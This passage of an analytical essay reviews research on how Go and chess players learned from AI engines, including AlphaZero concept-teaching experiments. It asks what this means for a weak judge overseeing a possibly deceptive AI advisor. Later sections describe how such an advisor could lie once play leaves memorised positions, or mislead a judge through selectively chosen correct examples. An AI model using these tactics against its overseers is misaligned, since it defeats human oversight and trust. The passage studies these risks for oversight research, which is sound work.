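Go players had apparently improved a little by the second quarter of 2017, when move quality in the trend that Choi and colleagues fitted was about 0.15 points above its earlier path. It was 0.39 points above that path in the last quarter of 2017 and 1.31 points above it at the end of 2019. These figures assume steady growth, so they can't be used to tell exactly when the improvement sped up. But they suggest that players took years to absorb what they saw from the engines. If so, some of the improvement after October 2017 could be a delayed benefit of AlphaGo's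 own games.

The comparison with players in military service is too imprecise to show whether moves alone helped. Between AlphaGo and Leela Zero, the gap fell by 0.076 points more for players outside the military than for those serving, with a standard error of 0.133. After Leela Zero, it fell by 0.278 points more, with a standard error of 0.094. Only the second result is statistically significant, and Shin and colleagues take this as evidence that moves alone didn't help.

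But the 95% confidence interval for the first period runs from an improvement of 0.34 points to a deterioration of 0.18, so the effect of moves alone could have been as large as the later effect. The two estimates differ by 0.202. If they were independent, the standard error of that difference would be about 0.163, and a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in five. Both estimates use the same data from before AlphaGo, which probably makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but the difference would be significant only if the estimates were strongly correlated.

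Shin and colleagues also checked whether military service by itself makes players worse. They compared players who served in 2015, before AlphaGo, with those who didn't, and found no significant effect. But the standard error was 0.090, so an effect had to be about 0.25 points or larger for the check to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That is nearly the size of the effect they attribute to the engines.

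Some players certainly learned something from moves alone. Ke Jie, then the world's top player, played at the 3-3 point on move seven against AlphaGo in May 2017, five months before Leela Zero was released. *The Alpha and Omega of Go* (The World of Chinese, 2017) reports that viewers gasped, because AlphaGo was the only player known to risk this in the opening. A few borrowed ideas like this might not show up in an average over thousands of games, and they may not have helped the players who borrowed them.

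An experiment could separate the effects of seeing an engine's preferred moves, its win rates and its continuations. One group of players would study with an engine that shows only its preferred move in any position they choose. A second group would also see win rates, and a third would see both win rates and continuations. The researchers would then test all the players without an engine, in positions none of them had studied.

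### Who improved, and at what stage

Choi and colleagues could not observe who used engines, so they compared players under 27 with older players, whom they expected to have taken up engines less eagerly. The two groups had similar trends in move quality before February 2017. Afterwards, the younger players improved by about 0.2 points per move more than the older players over the first 30 moves, after allowing for differences between individual players and their opponents.

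This probably understates the effect of engines, since many older players used them too. But younger players may pick up any new idea faster, including ideas that reach them through other people. A comparison between countries also suggests that engines helped. Players in China and South Korea improved more than players in Japan, where public interest in AlphaGo was much lower. Google searches for AlphaGo scored 4 in Japan, 92 in South Korea and 100 in China, though searches are only a rough guide to how professionals trained.

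Having an engine to practise against wasn't enough to make Go players better. Choi and colleagues found no improvement after the 2015 release of Crazy Stone, a Go program far weaker than professionals. They contrast this with Gaessler and Piezunka's finding that chess computers from before 2000 helped players who were weaker than the machines, mostly by giving them an opponent. In Go, players at every level improved once the engines were stronger than all of them. The weakest players gained the most, but only slightly more than the strongest. Relative to their earlier average losses, players in the bottom fifth improved by up to 49% and those in the top tenth by up to 45%.

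The advantage of younger players nearly disappears later in the game. It is 0.203 points per move when averaged over moves 1 to 30, and 0.050 when averaged over moves 1 to 180. If every game reached move 180, the average for moves 31 to 180 alone would be

(180 × 0.050 − 30 × 0.203) / 150 ≈ 0.02

or about a tenth of the advantage in the opening.

Choi and colleagues suggest that engines help most in the opening because players have the most possible moves and the greatest uncertainty there. This doesn't fit well with the Human-AI Gap, which is small at the start and peaks in the early middle game. Players had more room to improve in the middle game but improved less.

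Shin and colleagues offer a better explanation in the 2021 version of their study. Middle-game positions may be too complex, and vary too much between games, for players to discover or learn anything new from them. Players who mostly memorised would be expected to have this difficulty, but a player who understands the engine's ideas could have it too. For example, a player may know that a group of stones is weak but be unable to calculate whether it can escape.

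### Are players coping with more complex positions?

Cerioli and colleagues examined the part of the game where memory should help least. They measured "strategic tension", which is high when the outcome in one part of the board depends on what happens in many others.

They first divide each position into groups, meaning connected stones of one colour, and contested zones, meaning empty areas that KataGo doesn't confidently expect either player to own. They then add a stone at a random empty point and see how KataGo's forecast of ownership changes around each group and in each zone. They do this five times for each position. The strength of the link between two parts of the board is

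e^(−d/L) × |average of ΔᵢΔⱼ| × √(EᵢEⱼ) / 19

Δ is the change in forecast ownership in each part, d is the distance between the parts, and L is a length that shrinks as the board fills up. E gives more weight to groups that are close to capture when they face other groups, and to large contested zones. The 19 is the width of the board in lines.

The tension of the position is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these links. It measures how strongly a disturbance can spread through the network. Suppose a position has four parts. If links of strength 1 join them in two separate pairs, the tension is 1. If links of the same strength join every part to every other, the tension is 3, because a change in any part affects all the others.

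Cerioli and colleagues calculated the tension on the board in professional games from 1980 to 2026, using about 150 games from each four-year period. They chose tournaments with long thinking times so that the moves would reflect careful thought. Professional games after 2016 had more tension than those from 2000 to 2015, and Leela Zero's games had slightly more than either around the middle of the game.

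More tension doesn't mean better play, since beginners' games have even more of it than games of random moves. Beginners fight at close quarters and leave weak groups everywhere. Among amateurs, tension falls as players get stronger. To tell different kinds of tension apart, Cerioli and colleagues also measured how far each move was from the previous one and how many stones the players captured. By these measures, modern professionals are close to strong engines playing opponents of equal strength, and far from beginners. Professionals have been getting closer to the engines since the 1980s, mainly because they have been capturing more stones.

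To test whether players could have produced this tension by copying superficial habits, such as playing far from the previous move, the researchers generated artificial games. They chose moves at random but matched the typical distances and contacts between stones in real games. The artificial games based on a mixed group of tournament engines had the least tension of all, although those engines' real games had far more tension than professionals' games. So the tension seems to come from how the moves work together.

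Memorised openings could still help explain the rise in tension. Tension peaks at around moves 75 to 100, long after games have left known sequences, but stones in Go stay where they are unless captured. AlphaGo's version of the 3-3 invasion leaves the corner unsettled, so if a professional copies it on move 10, it may still be adding tension on move 80. To test this, researchers could have one engine continue from professional openings played before and after 2016. If the newer openings still lead to more tension, memorised openings could explain much of the rise.

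It is also unclear how much engines contributed to the increase. The statistically significant result is a straight-line increase over 47 years, which doesn't test for a jump in 2016. AlphaGo's victory and the release of Leela Zero fall in the same four-year period, so the data don't show which mattered more. Cerioli and colleagues link the start of the rise in 2008 to early engines such as Crazy Stone, but Choi and colleagues found that professionals' openings didn't improve after Crazy Stone's 2015 release.

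*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* shows that players now enter more complex positions, but its evidence doesn't fully support its title. Its error rates cover only professionals since 2016, so they can't show whether earlier professionals would have handled the same positions worse. The researchers describe the comparison with engines cautiously and conclude that handling this complexity remains harder for humans.

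Together with the Human-AI Gap, these results could also mean that players improved in the middle game, because positions there may have become more difficult while the average quality of moves stayed the same. Researchers could check this by comparing error rates before and after 2016 in positions with the same tension. Until somebody does, the flat middle-game gap is at best weak evidence that players learned nothing there.

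### Memorised or understood?

Many players describe their training as memorisation. Lee Sedol said learning from AI feels like looking at the answer sheet, according to Asia Business Daily's *It Felt Like Playing Tennis Against a Wall*. Global Times reports complaints that players are ruining Go by simply memorising the engines' moves. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* says professionals now practise daily with programs such as KataGo and copy the moves they suggest. Cerioli and colleagues also describe engines as part of daily training, citing a 2022 study of professionals by Kang, Yoon and Lee.

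Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player, spends more than 70% of his training time with KataGo, according to ABC 17 News. He writes in his book, as quoted in Go Magic's *Learning from Pro autobiographies #4*, that truly studying with AI means imagining and calculating moves beyond the ones it recommends. Digital Watch reports that he matches the engine's choice just over 37% of the time.

The match rates in professional games look a little like copying. After February 2017, younger players' rate of matching Leela Zero's first choice rose by 3.1 percentage points more than older players' did. Their rate of choosing one of its top five moves rose by only 1.8 points more. So about 40% of the younger players' extra matches replaced moves that were already among the engine's top five. Choi and colleagues think this happened because players prefer to learn the best move. But a player with a better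 general grasp of the game would also find the best move more often, so these numbers can't show whether the younger players were copying.

Choi and colleagues also found that move quality improved most when both players were young, which favours memorisation more clearly. They reason that these games most resemble the ones players study, because both sides have learned from engines. A player who relied on memory would need an opponent who played familiar moves. Young players may also improve each other's results in some other way, for instance by steering towards positions they both know well.

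Less variety in the openings is weaker evidence of copying than it seems. Choi and colleagues found that professionals relied on fewer corner patterns after engines became public, but players had also narrowed their choices before superhuman engines existed. Beheim mapped more than 118,000 professional games from four centuries, placing games with similar first 50 moves close together. In the early centuries, games stayed near a few openings. Later generations tried new ones and then spent years developing them. In what Beheim calls the Internet Era, players refined known openings and abandoned some old ones, but didn't move into any major new area of the map. People who can all study the same games will often agree on what works, whether or not they understand why.

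The best evidence that players understood what they learned from engines comes from the 2023 study by Shin and colleagues, in which players improved even when their moves differed from the engine's first choice. Memorisation probably can't explain all of that improvement.

Shin Jin-seo has also shown that he can play well in a game he couldn't have memorised. Lantz's *Go Lives* describes a match in which Shin played KataGo with a two-stone handicap, roughly one extra move at the start. He lost the first game and won the next two. Nobody knows how he would have done without years of training against engines, so the result doesn't show that engines taught him to play this well.

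Players may also learn something between memorising moves and understanding them. A reader of an essay on Go by Henrik Karlsson suggested that players can benefit from seeing continuations and refutations even if they are mostly training their pattern recognition. After studying thousands of positions, a player might sense that a move is good because similar moves worked in similar positions. Such a player would do well in new positions that resemble the ones they studied, without being able to explain why their moves work.

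I think this explanation, together with a lot of memorised openings, fits the evidence best. It would explain why players improved even when they departed from the engine's choices, and why the gains faded as positions became more varied.

### What this would do for a judge

A judge who has memorised the engine's move in a position can reject a bad recommendation there, but doesn't need an advisor for that move. A dishonest advisor who knows what the judge has studied could give perfect advice in those positions and start lying once the game has moved past them. Professional Go games move past memorised positions after about 20 moves, with most of the game still to come.

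Trained intuition would protect the judge for longer. With it, the judge would probably catch crude lies in ordinary middle-game positions. It would be least reliable for strange moves, where the judge has seen few similar positions and an honest engine's advice may be most useful. A deceptive advisor could also exploit the judge's experience with honest engines. Professionals have learned that moves they once considered bad can be excellent, so they might now be easier to persuade to accept a bad move that looks like an engine's.

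The 3-3 invasion shows how understanding the reasons for engines' moves would help someone judge advice. Suppose an advisor recommends the invasion and then, a few moves later, the textbook exchanges that AlphaGo leaves out. A judge who remembers only that engines often play the 3-3 point might accept this advice, but one who knows that those exchanges strengthen the opponent's outside stones could object, even in an unfamiliar position. That judge could also recognise a position where the outside influence is worthless and the exchanges do no harm.

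To test whether professionals have learned the reasons behind engines' moves or only memorised the moves, researchers could show them unfamiliar positions with two recommended moves, one from KataGo and the other a losing move chosen to look like an engine's. Both should be moves the players would rarely choose themselves. Professionals who had learned the reasons should pick the right move more often than those who had only memorised moves, and the difference should be largest in the positions least like those they had studied.

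## Grandmasters taught ideas taken from AlphaZero

Go professionals had to work out the ideas behind an engine's moves for themselves. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to do part of that work for chess players. They searched AlphaZero's neural network for ideas that don't appear in human games, then used example positions to teach those ideas to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. This approach is meant to improve the judge's own skill, whereas most proposals for helping a weak judge are meant to make advice easier to check.

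In one of their positions, White's queen and rooks are lined up against a weakened black king. Schut and colleagues expect most players to choose the natural move, capturing on h5 with a rook to try to break through. AlphaZero instead plays Qc1, which takes the queen back to White's first row, and then moves its pieces to the other side of the board. This looks wrong to a strong player because it relieves the pressure on the king just when the attack seems ready. It is also slow, so Black gets time to prepare. But it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. An honest advisor who recommended Qc1 would have the same problem Zane had with his pawn sacrifice.

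### Finding an idea inside the network

AlphaZero combines a network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search that tries out continuations. Each layer of the network turns a position into a list of numbers, z, called activations. In the two layers that Schut and colleagues concentrated on, z has 16,384 entries. The researchers represent a concept as a direction v in the space of all such lists. To measure how strongly a position shows the concept, they multiply each activation in z by the matching entry of v and add up the results, which gives v · z.

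Earlier work used similar methods to look for ideas that people already had. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, from 2022, reports that many human chess concepts can be predicted from the network's activations, although AlphaZero never saw a human game. Predicting a concept this way requires labelled examples, which researchers can't produce for an idea that nobody has had yet.

Schut and colleagues used the search instead of labels. From any position, the search produces a line that AlphaZero prefers and others that it rates as worse. If a concept is the reason for the preferred line, the positions along that line should show more of it. So they look for a v that satisfies

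v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

where z⁺ₜ comes from the preferred line and z⁻ₜ from a worse one. Among the vectors that satisfy this, they want the one whose entries have the smallest total size, which tends to set most entries to zero. (A vector of zeros would pass trivially, so a working version also has to require some positive margin.) If the point of a plan is to avoid something, the inequality is reversed.

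Too many vectors would fit a single comparison. Schut and colleagues add worse lines that branch off at later moves, so that v has to fit several decisions in a row. They ignore pairs of lines that AlphaZero rates about equally, because the choice between them may be arbitrary.

### Keeping the new and teachable ones

Many of the directions found this way represent familiar ideas or fit only one position. To avoid ideas that AlphaZero learned early in training, Schut and colleagues used positions where two versions of it, 75 Elo points apart, chose different moves. The stronger version would score about 61% against the weaker one, so the ideas that separate them are refinements.

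They then tested whether another network could learn each concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it to imitate the final version on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Students trained on the concept positions improved much more and quickly reached a level that had originally taken between 10,000 and 250,000 rounds of training.

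This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. The next one, for novelty, compared how well each v can be rebuilt from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in grandmasters' games:

novelty = (error using human patterns) − (error using AlphaZero's patterns)

Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if this was positive no matter how many patterns they used. That test removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

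A positive score is only modest evidence that an idea is new to people. The score compares samples of games as AlphaZero's network represents them, and the two samples are not very different. In one of the chosen layers, AlphaZero's games span 8,269 independent directions and the human games 7,857. Schut and colleagues accept that a concept may be closely related to ideas players already know, such as sacrificing material for a long-term advantage, and be new only in how it applies to certain positions. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) could identify human concepts in a different chess program with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers but only 50–65% in the deeper ones. This gives some independent support for looking deep in a network, but it doesn't show that the deeper layers contain ideas a person could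 learn.

To choose examples for people, Schut and colleagues looked for further positions in which v satisfies the same inequalities. They call these prototypes. The grandmasters received them as puzzles, with no name or description of the concept.

### What the grandmasters learned

Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles for each. They first chose moves without help, then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Schut and colleagues assigned the puzzles to the first and last phases at random and counted an answer as correct if it agreed with AlphaZero's.

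| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four grandmasters improved. Scores rose on eight of the ideas, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues conclude that the grandmasters could learn and apply most of the ideas, but call the result a proof of concept because there were so few participants.

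The reported average gain is 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because if a net eleven extra correct answers come from eight gains, three ties and two losses, it can't be much below 0.3. The average gain could still be statistically significant, but by a much smaller margin. Almost half of the gain comes from the grandmaster who started at zero. The other three went from 13 correct answers out of 40 to 19 out of 39, and chance would produce a difference at least that large about one time in seven.

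Two other explanations for the improvement are more worrying than chance. The grandmasters may have just got used to the format, since no comparison group solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's answers in between. They may also have learned only that the answer tends to be strange. After a dozen solutions like Qc1, a player might start rejecting the natural move without understanding the alternative any better.

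Schut and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, but argue that players at this level look for unusual ideas anyway, so a reminder to do so should affect them less than weaker players. Their argument is reasonable, and it would be easy to test by including positions in the final puzzles where the natural move is right. A player who had only learned to distrust natural moves would get those wrong.

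The student networks had a better control than the grandmasters did. Some networks studied random AlphaZero positions, and some grandmasters could have done the same. That comparison would have been useful because networks trained on concept positions also got better at random positions, so at least some of what they learned was more general than the concept.

Such an experiment would need many grandmasters. If half of the 22-point gain came from practice and from expecting surprises, a comparison group would reach 36% and the taught group 47%. Researchers would need about 310 answers from each group, or 26 grandmasters per group solving twelve puzzles each, to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. Using weaker players would be easier, but Schut and colleagues chose champions because they suspected that only experts at the edge of human knowledge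 could learn these ideas from examples.

### A sacrifice that depends on one pawn

The scores don't show whether the players understood the reasons for AlphaZero's moves, which were not always obvious. In one puzzle, the grandmaster wanted to put a bishop on e3, a sensible square near the centre. AlphaZero first puts it on g5, where Black can attack it by moving a pawn to h6, and then retreats it to e3. The bishop ends up on the square the grandmaster chose, but Black seems to have gained a free pawn move.

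A few moves later, AlphaZero gives up White's queen for a knight and a bishop, which is nine points for six by the usual count. White is still better because the pawn's move to h6 has weakened the protection around Black's king. If the pawn were still on its original square, White would be losing.

On this concept, the grandmaster improved from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four, and called the idea in another of the concept's puzzles "not natural". The players' comments suggest that they could often understand a move's purpose once they saw the continuation. It's less clear whether they could say what the examples had in common. Schut and colleagues weren't sure either. They mapped this concept's links to known concepts and found connections with gaining space and recapturing pieces, but those links don't define it. The grandmasters may have developed the same kind of trained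 intuition as Go professionals.

### Practice with chess computers

Far more evidence exists on a simpler kind of teaching, letting people play against a machine. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) covers about 20,000 tournament players and more than 500,000 games from 1970 to 2000. Chess computers went on sale in Western Europe in 1977 but were practically unavailable in the Soviet Union until 1989. If the computers helped, Western players should have pulled ahead between those dates, and Soviet players should have caught up afterwards.

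Gaessler and Piezunka compared each player with their own earlier results, allowing for age and general trends, and found that access to chess computers raised ratings by about 11 points. A player who gained 11 points would have an expected score of 51.6% against a formerly equal opponent. The effect was concentrated among players who were weaker than the best computer on sale that year. It was also larger where there were fewer chess events, which suggests that the computers were replacing scarce human opponents.

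Eleven points is small, but it is an average over everyone in the region, including people who never used a chess computer, because Gaessler and Piezunka knew only who could have bought one. A bigger problem is that much else changed in the Soviet Union around 1989. Their best answer is that the early machines always opened the same way when they played White, so people who trained with them mostly played White themselves. The quality of Western players' moves improved more with White than with Black, as one would expect if the computers were responsible, but the difference was not statistically significant.

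Training with computers also left players less prepared to punish blunders. An opponent's blunder raised a player's chance of winning by 32.4 percentage points without access to computers and by 29.6 with access. Players with access still won more often overall, so this was a small drawback. Gaessler and Piezunka attribute it to the computers' consistency, because someone who trains against an opponent that rarely blunders gets little practice at punishing blunders. A judge who studies only with a strong, honest engine could have a similar weakness, since they would see many good moves and very few bad ones chosen to look good.

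Weaker players also seem to gain most from newer technology. Ben-Moshe and Genesove (2026), in *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*, interpret recent results in classical chess as consistent with players at all levels adopting it and lower-rated ones gaining more. Among the best players, Magnus Carlsen said in 2019 that AlphaZero had made him "a very different player in terms of style", but Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, found that neural-network engines had not yet had a significant effect on such players' decisions. Champions have had superhuman engines at home for years, so if the four grandmasters did learn something new from a short course of puzzles, choosing the right examples may matter more than having the engine.

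### What a better-taught judge could do

Teaching could help a judge accept good moves that look like sabotage. A player who has studied retreats like Qc1 has some reason to consider one when an advisor recommends it. But the grandmasters still disagreed with AlphaZero on 27 of the 51 final puzzles, which tested ideas they had studied. Nobody tested whether they had also become better at rejecting bad advice, and they could have become worse at it.

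A dishonest teacher could mislead a judge using only correct examples. The queen sacrifice, for instance, works with the pawn on h6 and loses without it. The teacher could show the judge a dozen sound queen sacrifices, never mention the pawn, and later recommend the losing version. To protect the judge, the lessons would have to include positions where the idea fails, and someone other than the teacher would have to choose them. In chess, the judge's side could find such positions with a separate engine, but no such engine exists for alignment research.

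Schut and colleagues avoided part of this problem by taking the ideas from AlphaZero's activations, so they didn't rely on AlphaZero to choose or explain the lessons. A LessWrong post, *Unsupervised Methods for Concept Discovery in AlphaZero*, connects this to research on eliciting latent knowledge, which tries to find out what information an AI system has without relying on the system to report it honestly. Not needing honest reports is the most attractive feature of Schut and colleagues' method for a judge whose advisor may be deceptive.

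But the inequalities still treat the line AlphaZero prefers as the better one, which is safe for a program trained only to win. If a system sometimes chose bad moves on purpose, the same procedure could extract the idea behind those moves and present it as worth learning. Researchers would need independent evidence of which lines were good before using the results to teach anyone.

The teachability filter keeps only ideas that a weaker network could learn from examples. This makes sense for a course, but it excludes the ideas that are hardest to teach, and a deceptive advisor could still use those against a judge who had mastered every lesson.
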